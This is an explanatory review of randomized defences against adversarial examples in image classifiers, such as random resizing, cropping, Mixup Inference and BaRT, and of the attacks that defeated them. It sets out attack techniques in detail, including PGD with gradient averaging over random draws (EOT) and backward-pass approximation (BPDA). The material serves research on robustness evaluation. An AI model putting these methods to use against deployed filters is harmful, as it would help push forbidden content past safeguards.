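# Randomised input transformations and block or model switching as defences against adversarial examples, and the attacks that defeat them

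## Adversarial examples, gradients and the reason for adding randomness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually an image. For example, an attacker changes the pixel values of a cat photo by amounts a person would not notice, and a classifier that had recognised the cat now labels it a truck. Work on this problem in neural networks goes back to 2013. One family of defences makes the classifier behave differently on every run by cropping or resizing the image at random, sending it through a randomly chosen block of the network, or picking one of several models at random. The rationale is that an attacker who cannot predict what the classifier will compute next cannot compute a reliable attack on it. Whether this holds depends on how attackers find adversarial examples, which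 is easiest to see in a classifier with no randomness.

### How an attack finds its input

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels incorrectly. Researchers call the maximum allowed distance the perturbation budget and write it as ε. The most common measure is the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. The usual budget for small images is 8/255, which lets each pixel value move up or down by at most eight steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

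The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can refute a security claim that does not specify an attacker. They admit that a per-pixel limit matches real threats poorly, since a real attacker need not respect it, but argue for keeping it because a model that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

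Ordinary models fail under attack. One example is a normally trained network listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It correctly labels 94.78% of clean test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly under attack, is 0.0% at a budget of 8/255.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It turns the machinery of training around. Training computes how the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, responds to the network's weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss responds to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels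 to raise it:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(xᵢ, y) ) )

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, y is its true label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The attack uses only the sign of each rate, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, the step size α. Proj, the projection, then clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, with 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test.

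Projected gradient descent (PGD) could easily get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To check, Madry et al. restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. That made PGD a credible test of a defence, as long as the gradient is a useful guide to raising the loss.

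### What the attacker does not know

Defences that claim serious security claim it against a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, its weights and the full design of the defence. If the classifier is randomised, this attacker still has no access to the "test-time randomness (only the distribution)", as Athalye and colleagues put it. For example, if the defence crops each image at a random position, the attacker knows how likely each position is and can run as many practice crops as the available computing allows, but does not know which crop the deployed system will draw for the attacked image.

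A defender can fairly keep the random draw secret. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about its design is public except a small key. A good key is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system, and a fresh random draw meets both conditions. If the defender instead picks one random vector and adds it to every output, it is not a good key, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the observed outputs with the expected ones.

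Designers have hoped that the secret draw would protect the classifier in two ways. First, it could disrupt the search for an adversarial example. PGD needs a gradient at every step, and against a randomised classifier each gradient belongs to one draw. The next step uses another draw, whose gradient may point another way, so the steps partly cancel. Second, it could make a finished adversarial example less reliable. An image that fools the classifier under one crop may not fool it under a crop three pixels to the left, and the attacker can't choose the crop.

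Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, describe a common belief that randomness makes adversarial inputs harder to find. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, quote similar claims from papers proposing defences, including one that randomisation makes a network "much more robust to adversarial images". Both groups reject the belief for white-box attackers.

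Randomness may make the attacker's gradients noisy, and it may make an adversarial image fail on the next draw. The second effect would be the stronger defence. An attacker with enough computation can overcome noisy gradients by drawing many times, averaging the gradients and stepping along the average, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). More computation does not help if every image within the perturbation budget fools the classifier on only a few draws. But the attacker is looking for the image that works on as many draws as possible, so the defender has to show that no image within the budget works on many of them. The failure of PGD to find one is much weaker evidence than that.

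### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it deprives the attacker of a useful gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. An attacker who finds them another way will still fool the model within the same perturbation budget. A robust defence would remove these examples, or at least make them rarer.

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences that claimed white-box security at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 relied on gradient masking. Some of the seven used operations that have no proper gradient, some used randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or blew up. The team's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. It is a sign of masking if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, or if accuracy stays above zero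 when the attacker may change the image without limit.

Defences kept failing even after researchers knew about the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to defeat thirteen later defences. Nearly all of these had come with adaptive attacks, which their own developers had designed with the defence in mind.

A more recent case shows that the effect can be small and easy to miss. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a filter for the internal signals of a trained network. The filter appeared to raise a leading model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.07% to a record 72.08%. RobustBench now lists the filtered model at 68.94%, based on an attack with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This attack uses the real filter in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass to recover a gradient.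 The record was an artefact of a bad gradient, and the filtered model now scores below the original.

### Counting errors when the answer varies

A randomised classifier, unlike a deterministic one, may be right about an attacked image on some draws and wrong on others, so evaluators have to decide how to score it. Suppose the classifier gets one attacked image wrong on 20% of draws, so the probability p of a correct answer is 0.8.

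| Counting rule | How it works | Result for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Average over draws | Score the image by p | 0.8 of a correct answer |
| Majority vote | Classify 11 times, return the commonest answer | Correct about 99% of the time |
| At least one error in N tries | The attacker wins with a single error; the image survives with probability pᴺ | Survives 3 tries 51% of the time, 10 tries 11% |

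Every row uses the same image and classifier, but the result depends on the rule. The attack mostly failed under the first rule, failed almost entirely under the second, and succeeds under the last if the attacker can keep trying.

The difference persists over a whole test set. If a randomised classifier gets every attacked image wrong on 20% of draws, and a deterministic classifier always gets the same 20% of the images wrong, both have a robust accuracy of 80% averaged over draws. A vote over many draws raises the randomised classifier's accuracy to nearly 100%, and giving the attacker ten tries lowers it to about 11%, while the deterministic classifier stays at 80% in both cases. Lucas and colleagues show this algebraically: for a deterministic classifier p is 0 or 1, so pᴺ equals p, while for any value in between pᴺ shrinks as N grows. A randomised classifier's robust accuracy is therefore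 hard to interpret unless the paper states which scoring rule it used.

The appropriate rule depends on the system. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter can resubmit it after a refusal and needs to succeed only once. A vote changes the system itself, because the defender now runs eleven classifications instead of one and gets an answer that barely varies.

### The yardstick: adversarial training

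The defence against which researchers usually measure others involves no randomness at prediction time. Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns and trains it on the results. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The inner part is a search for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most, which PGD solves approximately. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those worst cases, averaged over the training images x and their labels y. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Many later defences claimed much better results, but these figures have held up. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% and found no sign of masking, and RobustBench lists 44.04% under AutoAttack, a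 fixed suite of four strong attacks.

This robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The same network reached 95.2% with normal training, about eight points higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared models across the leaderboard with normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10.

Randomised smoothing also adds noise at prediction time, but it does so to support a proof, not to hide anything from the attacker. The classifier makes many copies of the input (100 in the original 2019 work), adds fresh Gaussian noise to each and returns the majority answer, or abstains if no class wins clearly. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so a class with a large majority keeps it. With noise of standard deviation σ, if the winning class gets a share p of noisy copies above one half,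 no change of Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can overturn the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.8, that guaranteed distance is 0.84σ. The argument holds even if the attacker knows everything. Lucas and colleagues tested this by fixing the random seed so that every prediction used the same noise. Once the vote covered about five copies, PGD did equally well against the fixed and random versions. Gao and colleagues find no evidence that random pre-processing helps against white-box attackers, but they make an exception for smoothing because it can certify a decision.

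### Where the record stands

An adversarially trained network from 2024 ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. It was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. A larger MeanSparse model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which Bunzel gives as the highest figure, but only 73.10% when BPDA is used. The leaderboard is a little out of date, since its newest model is from 2024, as Bunzel notes. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy for an adversarially trained transformer that RobustBench does not list, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The 98 robust models in Bunzel's count average only 53.44%.

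One randomised classifier has a higher reported accuracy under attack than any of these. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network of coupled oscillators that start each prediction in random states. They measured 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 draws. They present the deterministic leaderboard figures only as context because the attack protocols differ. Since attacks have defeated earlier randomised defences, other researchers need to attack this one before its result can count as a record.

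*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a scaling study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with model and data size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. A defence that reports 90% or more at this budget would have to reach that ceiling, about fifteen points above the best adversarially trained models, so it was more likely tested with a weak attack.

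## Random resizing, cropping and mixing of images

The easiest way to make a classifier unpredictable is to randomly alter the input image and leave the network unchanged. Two research groups published defences of this kind in November 2017. Both papers appeared at ICLR 2018, and Athalye and colleagues included them in their study of gradient masking.

### Resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of a finished network. The network needs no retraining, and the extra steps take very little computing. They worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a size of 299 by 299 pixels. Each prediction then goes as follows:

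1. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 330 and resize the image to r by r pixels.
2. Place the resized image at a random position in a square of 331 by 331 pixels and fill the rest of the square with zeros.
3. Classify the result with the ordinary network.

An image of size r fits into the square at 332 − r positions in each direction. Adding up (332 − r)² over the 32 sizes gives 12,528 possible patterns.

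Xie and colleagues expected this to work because attacks with many steps tend to overfit. Such an attack tunes the perturbation to one network and to one size and position of the image, so a small shift may spoil it. They tested the idea on 5,000 images that all their networks already classified correctly, so accuracy on clean images without the defence was 100% by construction. The random steps lowered it by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

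They tested three attackers. The weakest does not know about the random steps and attacks the network without them. The second knows about them but computes gradients for only one pattern, with the image at its original size in the middle of the square. The strongest computes gradients for 21 fixed patterns together and looks for one perturbation that works on all of them. The table gives the accuracy that the defended Inception-v3 network kept in each case. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the maximum allowed size, here 10/255. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack take many steps and look for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

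| Attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker uses 1 pattern | Attacker uses 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Without the random steps, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner reduced the same network's accuracy to 0%, so the defence appears to stop them almost completely. Xie and colleagues also limited the random choice to four positions one pixel apart, let the attacker use three of them and tested on the fourth. The network was still 97.2% accurate against DeepFool and 70.2% accurate against Carlini–Wagner.

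These numbers may reflect the fragility of the adversarial images more than the strength of the defence. An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change produces an image that has only just crossed the boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance can move it back across. In the paper's appendix, randomly changing the brightness, without resizing or padding, raised accuracy against DeepFool from 0% to 79.4%. An attacker who expected a disturbance would push the image further past the boundary.

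The last column should also have been a warning. Against Carlini–Wagner, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 62.9% when the attacker used 21 patterns instead of one, and 21 is less than 0.2% of the 12,528 available. Xie and colleagues did not test attacks on more patterns. They wrote that an attack on all 12,528 was "computationally impossible" and might not converge.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) records that the defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second in the defence track of a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference. Xie and colleagues give its score as 0.924 against 156 attacks, in a field of 107 entries. The adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and would have come 56th. But the contest entry averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns, so it worked more like a vote than a single random draw. Every defence faced the same pool of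 attacks, so the ranking measures resistance to general-purpose attacks, not to an attack built for random resizing.

### Cropping, rebuilding and quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five ways of cleaning an ImageNet picture before classification:

- Cropping takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarges each to full size and averages the 30 predictions.
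- Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels.
- JPEG compression saves the image at quality 75 out of 100 and reopens it.
- Total variation minimisation drops pixels at random, each with probability one half, and rebuilds the smoothest image that agrees with the ones left.
- Image quilting rebuilds the whole picture from 5-by-5-pixel patches of clean photographs, out of a database of a million. For each place it finds the ten closest patches, picks one at random and hides the seams.

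Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression involve no randomness. Guo and colleagues thought this made them weaker defences, and expected the last two transformations to work best.

Total variation minimisation solves a small optimisation problem for every image x:

min over z of ‖ M ⊙ (z − x) ‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is a random mask that is 1 at the surviving pixels and 0 elsewhere. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ, set to 0.03, controls the weight given to smoothness. An adversarial perturbation consists mostly of small, fine-grained differences, so the TV term tends to remove it. Quilting goes further because none of the attacker's pixels reach the network, although the attacker can still influence which patches the defence picks.

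In all the tests, the attacker did not know that the transformation existed. In what Guo and colleagues call the grey-box setting, the attacker has the network and its weights. In their black-box setting, the attacker has only a standard network, and the defender uses a different network trained on transformed images.

In the best-known result, from the black-box setting, quilting withstood 80–90% of attacks. That experiment always used the single closest patch, so the quilting was not random. Random quilting was tested on retrained networks in the grey-box setting, where it kept 31–40% accuracy, depending on the attack, compared with 41–50% for cropping and 31–48% for total variation minimisation. Quilting had looked strongest in the black-box setting, but it was on average the weakest of the three once the attacker had the right weights. Accuracy on clean images was 65–70% with the defences,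 compared with 76% for the undefended network.

Guo and colleagues had a harder goal, a defence that still works when the attacker has information about it, and they criticised earlier defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle. They argued that theirs would satisfy it because a transformation with no usable gradient blocks the standard attacks, and a random one forces the attacker to fool the network on a distribution of images instead of one. But none of their experiments included an attacker who tried to overcome these obstacles.

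### Averaging over the random draws

An attacker who has to fool the network on a whole distribution of images can make that the goal of the attack. This is what EOT does, a method that Athalye had introduced with other co-authors in 2017 for inputs that undergo a random transformation before they reach the classifier. Let t be one random transformation, T the distribution from which the defence draws it, and f the network. Ordinary PGD raises the loss of f(x). EOT raises the average loss over the draws:

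max over x′ within the budget of E over t from T [ L( f(t(x′)), y ) ]

To climb this average, the attacker needs its gradient. Take a defence with finitely many transformations, such as the 12,528 patterns of Xie and colleagues, and let p(t) be the probability of each. The average is then just a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

∇ₓ Σ p(t) · L( f(t(x)), y ) = Σ p(t) · ∇ₓ L( f(t(x)), y )

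The gradient of the expectation (left side) equals the expectation of the gradient (right side) because the probabilities p(t) do not depend on x. Changing a pixel does not change the probability of any crop or position. For a continuous range of transformations, an integral replaces the sum, and the equality still holds under mild smoothness conditions.

The right side is something an attacker can estimate from n random draws:

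ĝ = (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L( f(tᵢ(x)), y ), for i = 1 to n

PGD then uses ĝ in place of the single gradient and draws new transformations at the next step. Resizing, cropping and padding only move pixels or blend neighbouring ones, so the attacker can easily backpropagate through them.

Two pixels are enough to see the effect. Suppose a network computes the score 3a − b from pixels a and b, and the attacker wants to raise it. Half the time, the defence swaps the pixels first. The gradient is (3, −1) with the pixels in place and (−1, 3) after a swap, and the average is (1, 1). The attacker may change each pixel by ε and uses only the signs:

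| Source of the step | Step | Change if in place | Change if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, pixels in place | (ε, −ε) | +4ε | −4ε |
| One draw, pixels swapped | (−ε, ε) | −4ε | +4ε |
| Averaged gradient | (ε, ε) | +2ε | +2ε |

With one draw per step, the attacker gains nothing on average. Averaging the gradients from both draws gives a direction that neither gradient gives alone, and a step in that direction works on both draws. The attacker can estimate this average instead of computing it exactly. The estimate has the right signs 89% of the time with ten random draws and 99.5% of the time with thirty.

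The number of transformations an attacker needs to sample per step depends on how much the gradients vary between transformations, not on how many transformations exist. An attacker facing 12,528 patterns therefore does not need to compute 12,528 gradients per step.

The swap does weaken the attack in this example, cutting the gain from 4ε to 2ε. If fooling the network required a rise of 3ε, no single perturbation would work on both draws, and the attacker could succeed at most half the time. How much protection a random transformation gives therefore depends on whether the transformed versions of an image share a strong enough direction of attack.

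### Operations with no usable gradient

EOT needs a gradient for each draw, and some of the transformations in Guo and colleagues' list don't provide a useful one. Rounding brightness to eight levels produces a step function, whose gradient is zero within each step and undefined at the jumps, so PGD leaves the image unchanged. Quilting has a similar problem because its choice of patch also changes in jumps.

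Athalye and colleagues got round this with BPDA, the method that later corrected the MeanSparse record. It exploits the fact that a cleaning step g is supposed to leave the picture looking much the same, so that g(x) ≈ x. If g is close to the function that returns its input unchanged, its slope is close to 1 on average, even if its exact slope is zero or does not exist. The attacker therefore uses

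∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

The attacker passes the image through the real transformation g, computes the network's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the original image as if the transformation were not there. For the staircase, this replaces the steps with a straight ramp that rises by the same total amount. If g is not close to the identity, the attacker looks for another smooth function that resembles g.

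The substitute should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass as well, the attack was useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. With the real operation in the forward pass, the attacker always tests the network on the image it will actually receive, and only the direction of the next step is approximate. The attack needs more steps because each one is slightly off. The approximation also fails on long chains of transformations.

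When a transformation is random and has no gradient, the attacker combines the two methods. The attacker samples a transformation, applies it in the forward pass, treats it as the identity in the backward pass, and averages the gradients over repeated samples.

### What the attacks did to the two defences

Athalye and colleagues ran white-box attacks on both defences, using Inception-v3 and 1,000 random ImageNet test images. They had to make the model assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

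Athalye and colleagues attacked the random resizing of Xie and colleagues with EOT alone, using a budget of 0.031 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and every image was classified as its target class. Xie and colleagues had measured the 32.8% accuracy in the earlier table against an attack with a larger budget of 10/255. According to Athalye and colleagues, that attack overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns. EOT prevents this by drawing new random patterns at every step.

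The ten-out-of-ten rule is the hardest one for the attacker. Even so, almost every image had one small perturbation that worked at practically any size and position, which shows that a strong common direction exists here.

Against the transformations listed by Guo and colleagues, they used EOT for cropping, BPDA for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both methods for total variation minimisation and quilting. They limited the perturbation to 1% of the image's Euclidean length, the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. At that size the strongest defences had kept more than 60% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 0%, again with every image classified as its target class. Guo and colleagues had made their main comparison at 6%, about six times the perturbation this attack needed.

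This attacker knows the transformation, unlike the attackers in the original tests. After talking to the defence's developers, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks full details of the quilting. But those details are part of the design, and under Kerckhoffs' principle a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret. Guo and colleagues had called the random draw crucial, but it did not help against this attacker.

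### The same result on another task

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. They studied networks that label each pixel of an image, for example as road or person, rather than the image as a whole. They scored each network by how much the regions it labelled overlapped with the correct ones, and measured robustness as the share of that score it kept under attack.

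Their first finding explains why random resizing looks so effective against an attacker who ignores it. They took a network that can process a picture at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and made an attack at full size. The attack cut the network to 15.5% of its normal score at that size, but the network kept 96.9% when it processed the same picture at half size. They then made an attack on all three sizes together, which left the network with between 17% and 20% of its normal score at every size. Convolutional networks react differently to the same picture at different scales, so an attack made for one scale fails at another, but an attacker can target several scales at once.

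Arnab and colleagues then tried four random transformations: JPEG compression at a random quality, blurring by a random amount, random shifts of colour, and conversion to grey with random weights for red, green and blue. Scores on clean images dropped by at most about 2%. All four transformations helped against an attack that ignored them, and JPEG compression and blurring helped a great deal. When the attack averaged its gradients over just 10 random draws, colour shifts and grey conversion no longer helped, while JPEG compression and blurring kept a marginal benefit. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so they used the gradient of the identity function instead, as in BPDA.

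They also tested attacks prepared for the wrong transformation. Perturbations made for JPEG compression or blurring transferred poorly to a network that used grey conversion or colour shifts, but perturbations made for grey conversion transferred fairly well to networks that used the other transformations. Hiding the type of transformation therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on which transformation the attacker guesses.

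BPDA and averaging over the randomness both matter, as a later defence called ME-Net shows. ME-Net drops pixels at random and fills the gaps by assuming that the picture has a simple overall structure, much like the total variation method. Its developers tested it with BPDA but did not average over the random masks. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the reported 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. When they averaged each gradient over 40 masks, accuracy fell to 15%. A version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%. The same network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the developers had used the weaker attack to produce the training examples and the network was not trained on the strongest ones.

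Averaging is the safe choice for an attacker who does not know how much the draws differ, but Gao and colleagues later found that it is unnecessary against many defences of this type.

### Blending the input with other images

A crop or a small shift leaves the image close to the original, which may be why one perturbation can work on all the variants. *Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) makes a much larger random change by blending the input with a different photograph.

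The idea starts from mixup, a training method in which the network learns from blends of two training images. A blend of 60% cat and 40% truck gets the label 60% cat, 40% truck. This pushes the network towards behaving linearly between images. Mixup Inference uses the same operation at prediction time. It draws a clean image xₛ, computes

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)xₛ

with λ around 0.5 or 0.6, classifies the blend, and averages the outputs over 30 such draws. In the version that matters here, xₛ always comes from a class other than the one the network predicts for the input. If the input is adversarial, that prediction is the attacker's label, so the added images never lend it support. For an ideally linear network and a clean CIFAR-10 image with λ = 0.6, the true class ends up with a score of 0.6 and each of the nine others with about 0.04, so the answer survives the blending.

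Pang and colleagues give two reasons why blending should defeat an attack. It shrinks the perturbation δ to λδ, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 4.8/255, and it places the perturbation on a random blend instead of the image it was made for. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because blending shrinks the original image by the same factor and so weakens the evidence for the true class as well as the perturbation. The second applies only if the attacker made the perturbation for the unblended image. Their analysis derives a condition under which blending weakens a given perturbation, and they check it on 100 images with ordinary PGD. The analysis does not bound the effect of a perturbation optimised for the blends.

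Most of their experiments used an attacker unaware of the defence. A network that combined adversarial training with mixup kept 42.5% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD at 8/255, and Mixup Inference raised this to 63.3%. They also adapted the two 2017 defences to the small CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the same network, where random resizing and padding reached 57.9% and random cropping 60.3%. Either of these older defences therefore gave most of the apparent gain from Mixup Inference. Mixup Inference also lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 84.2%.

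Pang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, which left the defended network with roughly 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues found that figure suspicious, because an attack designed for a defence should do far better than one that ignores it, so they looked for the reason in the code. The appendix by Pang and colleagues describes averaging the gradients at every step, as EOT does, but their code ran a separate attack for each blend and averaged the finished perturbations. Their main text explains that they did this because each blend led to different clipping at the limits of the pixel range.

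The two-pixel example shows why the order of averaging and taking the sign matters. Attacking the unswapped pixels gives the perturbation (ε, −ε), and attacking the swapped ones gives (−ε, ε). Their average is (0, 0), which leaves the image unchanged. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign gives (ε, ε), which works on both. Taking the sign first discards how strongly each pixel matters, and averaging the finished perturbations cannot recover that information.

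Tramèr and colleagues therefore computed the gradient through the whole defence, including the blending, and drew new images to blend at each of 50 steps. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network without Mixup Inference. The defence thus raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.5, and they thought that more steps or repetitions would probably remove some of that gain. They call this attack EOT in their conference paper but say in the longer version that they did not need EOT. The calculation is the same in both, because the defence already averages over many blends and so its gradient is an average too.

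Tramèr and colleagues also concluded more generally that a defence rarely gains from randomness unless there is a principled reason to include it. They based this on a speech-recognition defence in the same study, which transcribes an opening part of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript, expecting a mismatch if the recording is adversarial. To make the defence harder to beat, the length of the opening can be chosen at random, between 20% and 80% of the recording. Tramèr and colleagues optimised their attack for openings of 25%, 50% and 75% at the same time, and found that it also worked for the lengths in between. They fooled the system on every recording, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

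## Long chains of random transformations

The random transformations of 2017 failed because one perturbation worked on nearly every draw. A defender can respond by applying many different transformations in a row. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues built such a defence, BaRT, in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019). A re-evaluation in 2022 found it much weaker than reported, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still listed it among the state-of-the-art defences.

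### How BaRT transforms an image

BaRT has 25 transformations in ten groups. Five groups hold a single transformation each: coarser colours, JPEG compression, a swirl around a point, added noise, and a disturbance of the image's frequencies. The other five hold several variants each of zooming, colour shifts, contrast changes, conversion to grey and denoising. The defender first fixes a number k, at most ten. Each prediction then goes as follows:

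1. Pick k of the ten groups at random, and one transformation from each.
2. Put them in a random order.
3. Draw the settings of each one at random, such as a JPEG quality between 55 and 95, or a crop of 10 to 50 pixels from each edge.
4. Apply them one after another and classify the result.

The network also trains on images transformed in this way, so it learns to cope with them.

Each extra step multiplies the number of possible chains. Any of ten groups can come first and any of the remaining nine second, so a chain of k steps has 10!/(10 − k)! ordered choices of groups. That is 90 for two steps, 30,240 for five and 3.6 million for ten. The variants within the groups raise the totals to about 1.5 million chains for k = 5 and 2.4 billion for k = 10, before counting the random settings, compared with 12,528 patterns for random resizing and padding.

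### The case for BaRT

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* explains why its designers combined many transformations. They could defeat each transformation every time when it was used alone, but they expected the full set to be far harder to defeat because a single perturbation would have to survive all the possible chains. They tested the defence on ImageNet using PGD with both BPDA and EOT, averaging over up to 40 draws per step. Top-5 accuracy in the table is the share of images for which the true label is among the network's five best guesses.

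| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues claimed a 24-fold improvement over earlier work (36% divided by 1.5%). But the adversarially trained network in that comparison was trained on one-step FGSM examples, so it was a weak baseline against PGD. Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer, never succeeded when BaRT used ten transformations. NVIDIA also counts the computation needed for an attack as part of the protection. Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of the company's DGX machines.

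Unlike the designers of the 2017 defences, these designers had tested their own defence with the right kinds of attack. They also looked at why the attack failed. They compared the gradients at successive PGD steps using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average absolute similarity was 0.28 without transformations, but only 0.016 with ten. With five transformations, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 520 lowered accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. The designers took these results as evidence that no single perturbation could survive the random transformations.

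Another explanation fits both observations. A suitable perturbation may exist, but the attacker's gradient may be too inaccurate for the steps to reach it, even if the attacker takes more of them.

### A poor substitute for the gradient

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested this second explanation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because its designers, who helped with details, could not release the code or the trained network. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and applied ten transformations per prediction. The attack used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one.

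For BPDA, the BaRT attack had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and, with a few exceptions, used that network's gradient even when the transformation had a usable gradient of its own. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this with treating every transformation as the identity, and with using the exact gradient where one exists and the trained network's gradient otherwise.

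| Source of the gradient | Full BaRT | Only differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained substitutes | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Robust accuracy on full BaRT fell by more than half, although the defence, perturbation budget and number of attack steps were unchanged. Attacking as if the transformations did not exist also worked better than using the trained substitutes. Removing the non-differentiable transformations made almost no difference to robust accuracy against the best attack, so they had added little protection.

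No amount of training could have made the substitute networks reproduce BaRT's zoom, which crops 10 to 50 pixels off each edge and enlarges the rest to full size. Each substitute has five layers that reach two pixels in every direction and one that reaches a single pixel, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels up to about 11 away. A pixel in the corner of the zoomed image comes from a point 10 to 50 pixels further in, which is usually beyond that range.

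Sitawarin and colleagues suggest other causes. Training may have stopped at a poor solution. The substitutes were also trained on untouched images, but during an attack most of them receive images that earlier transformations have distorted. Finally, the attacker multiplies the gradients along the chain, so one bad substitute can spoil the result. As a rough illustration, if each of ten substitutes kept 90% of the right direction, the whole chain would keep only about 35%.

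All the substitutes had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. That threshold is loose, because on a scale from 0 to 1 an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, or about 25/255, which is more than the attacker's entire budget. A substitute can produce a picture that looks about right and still give a useless gradient.
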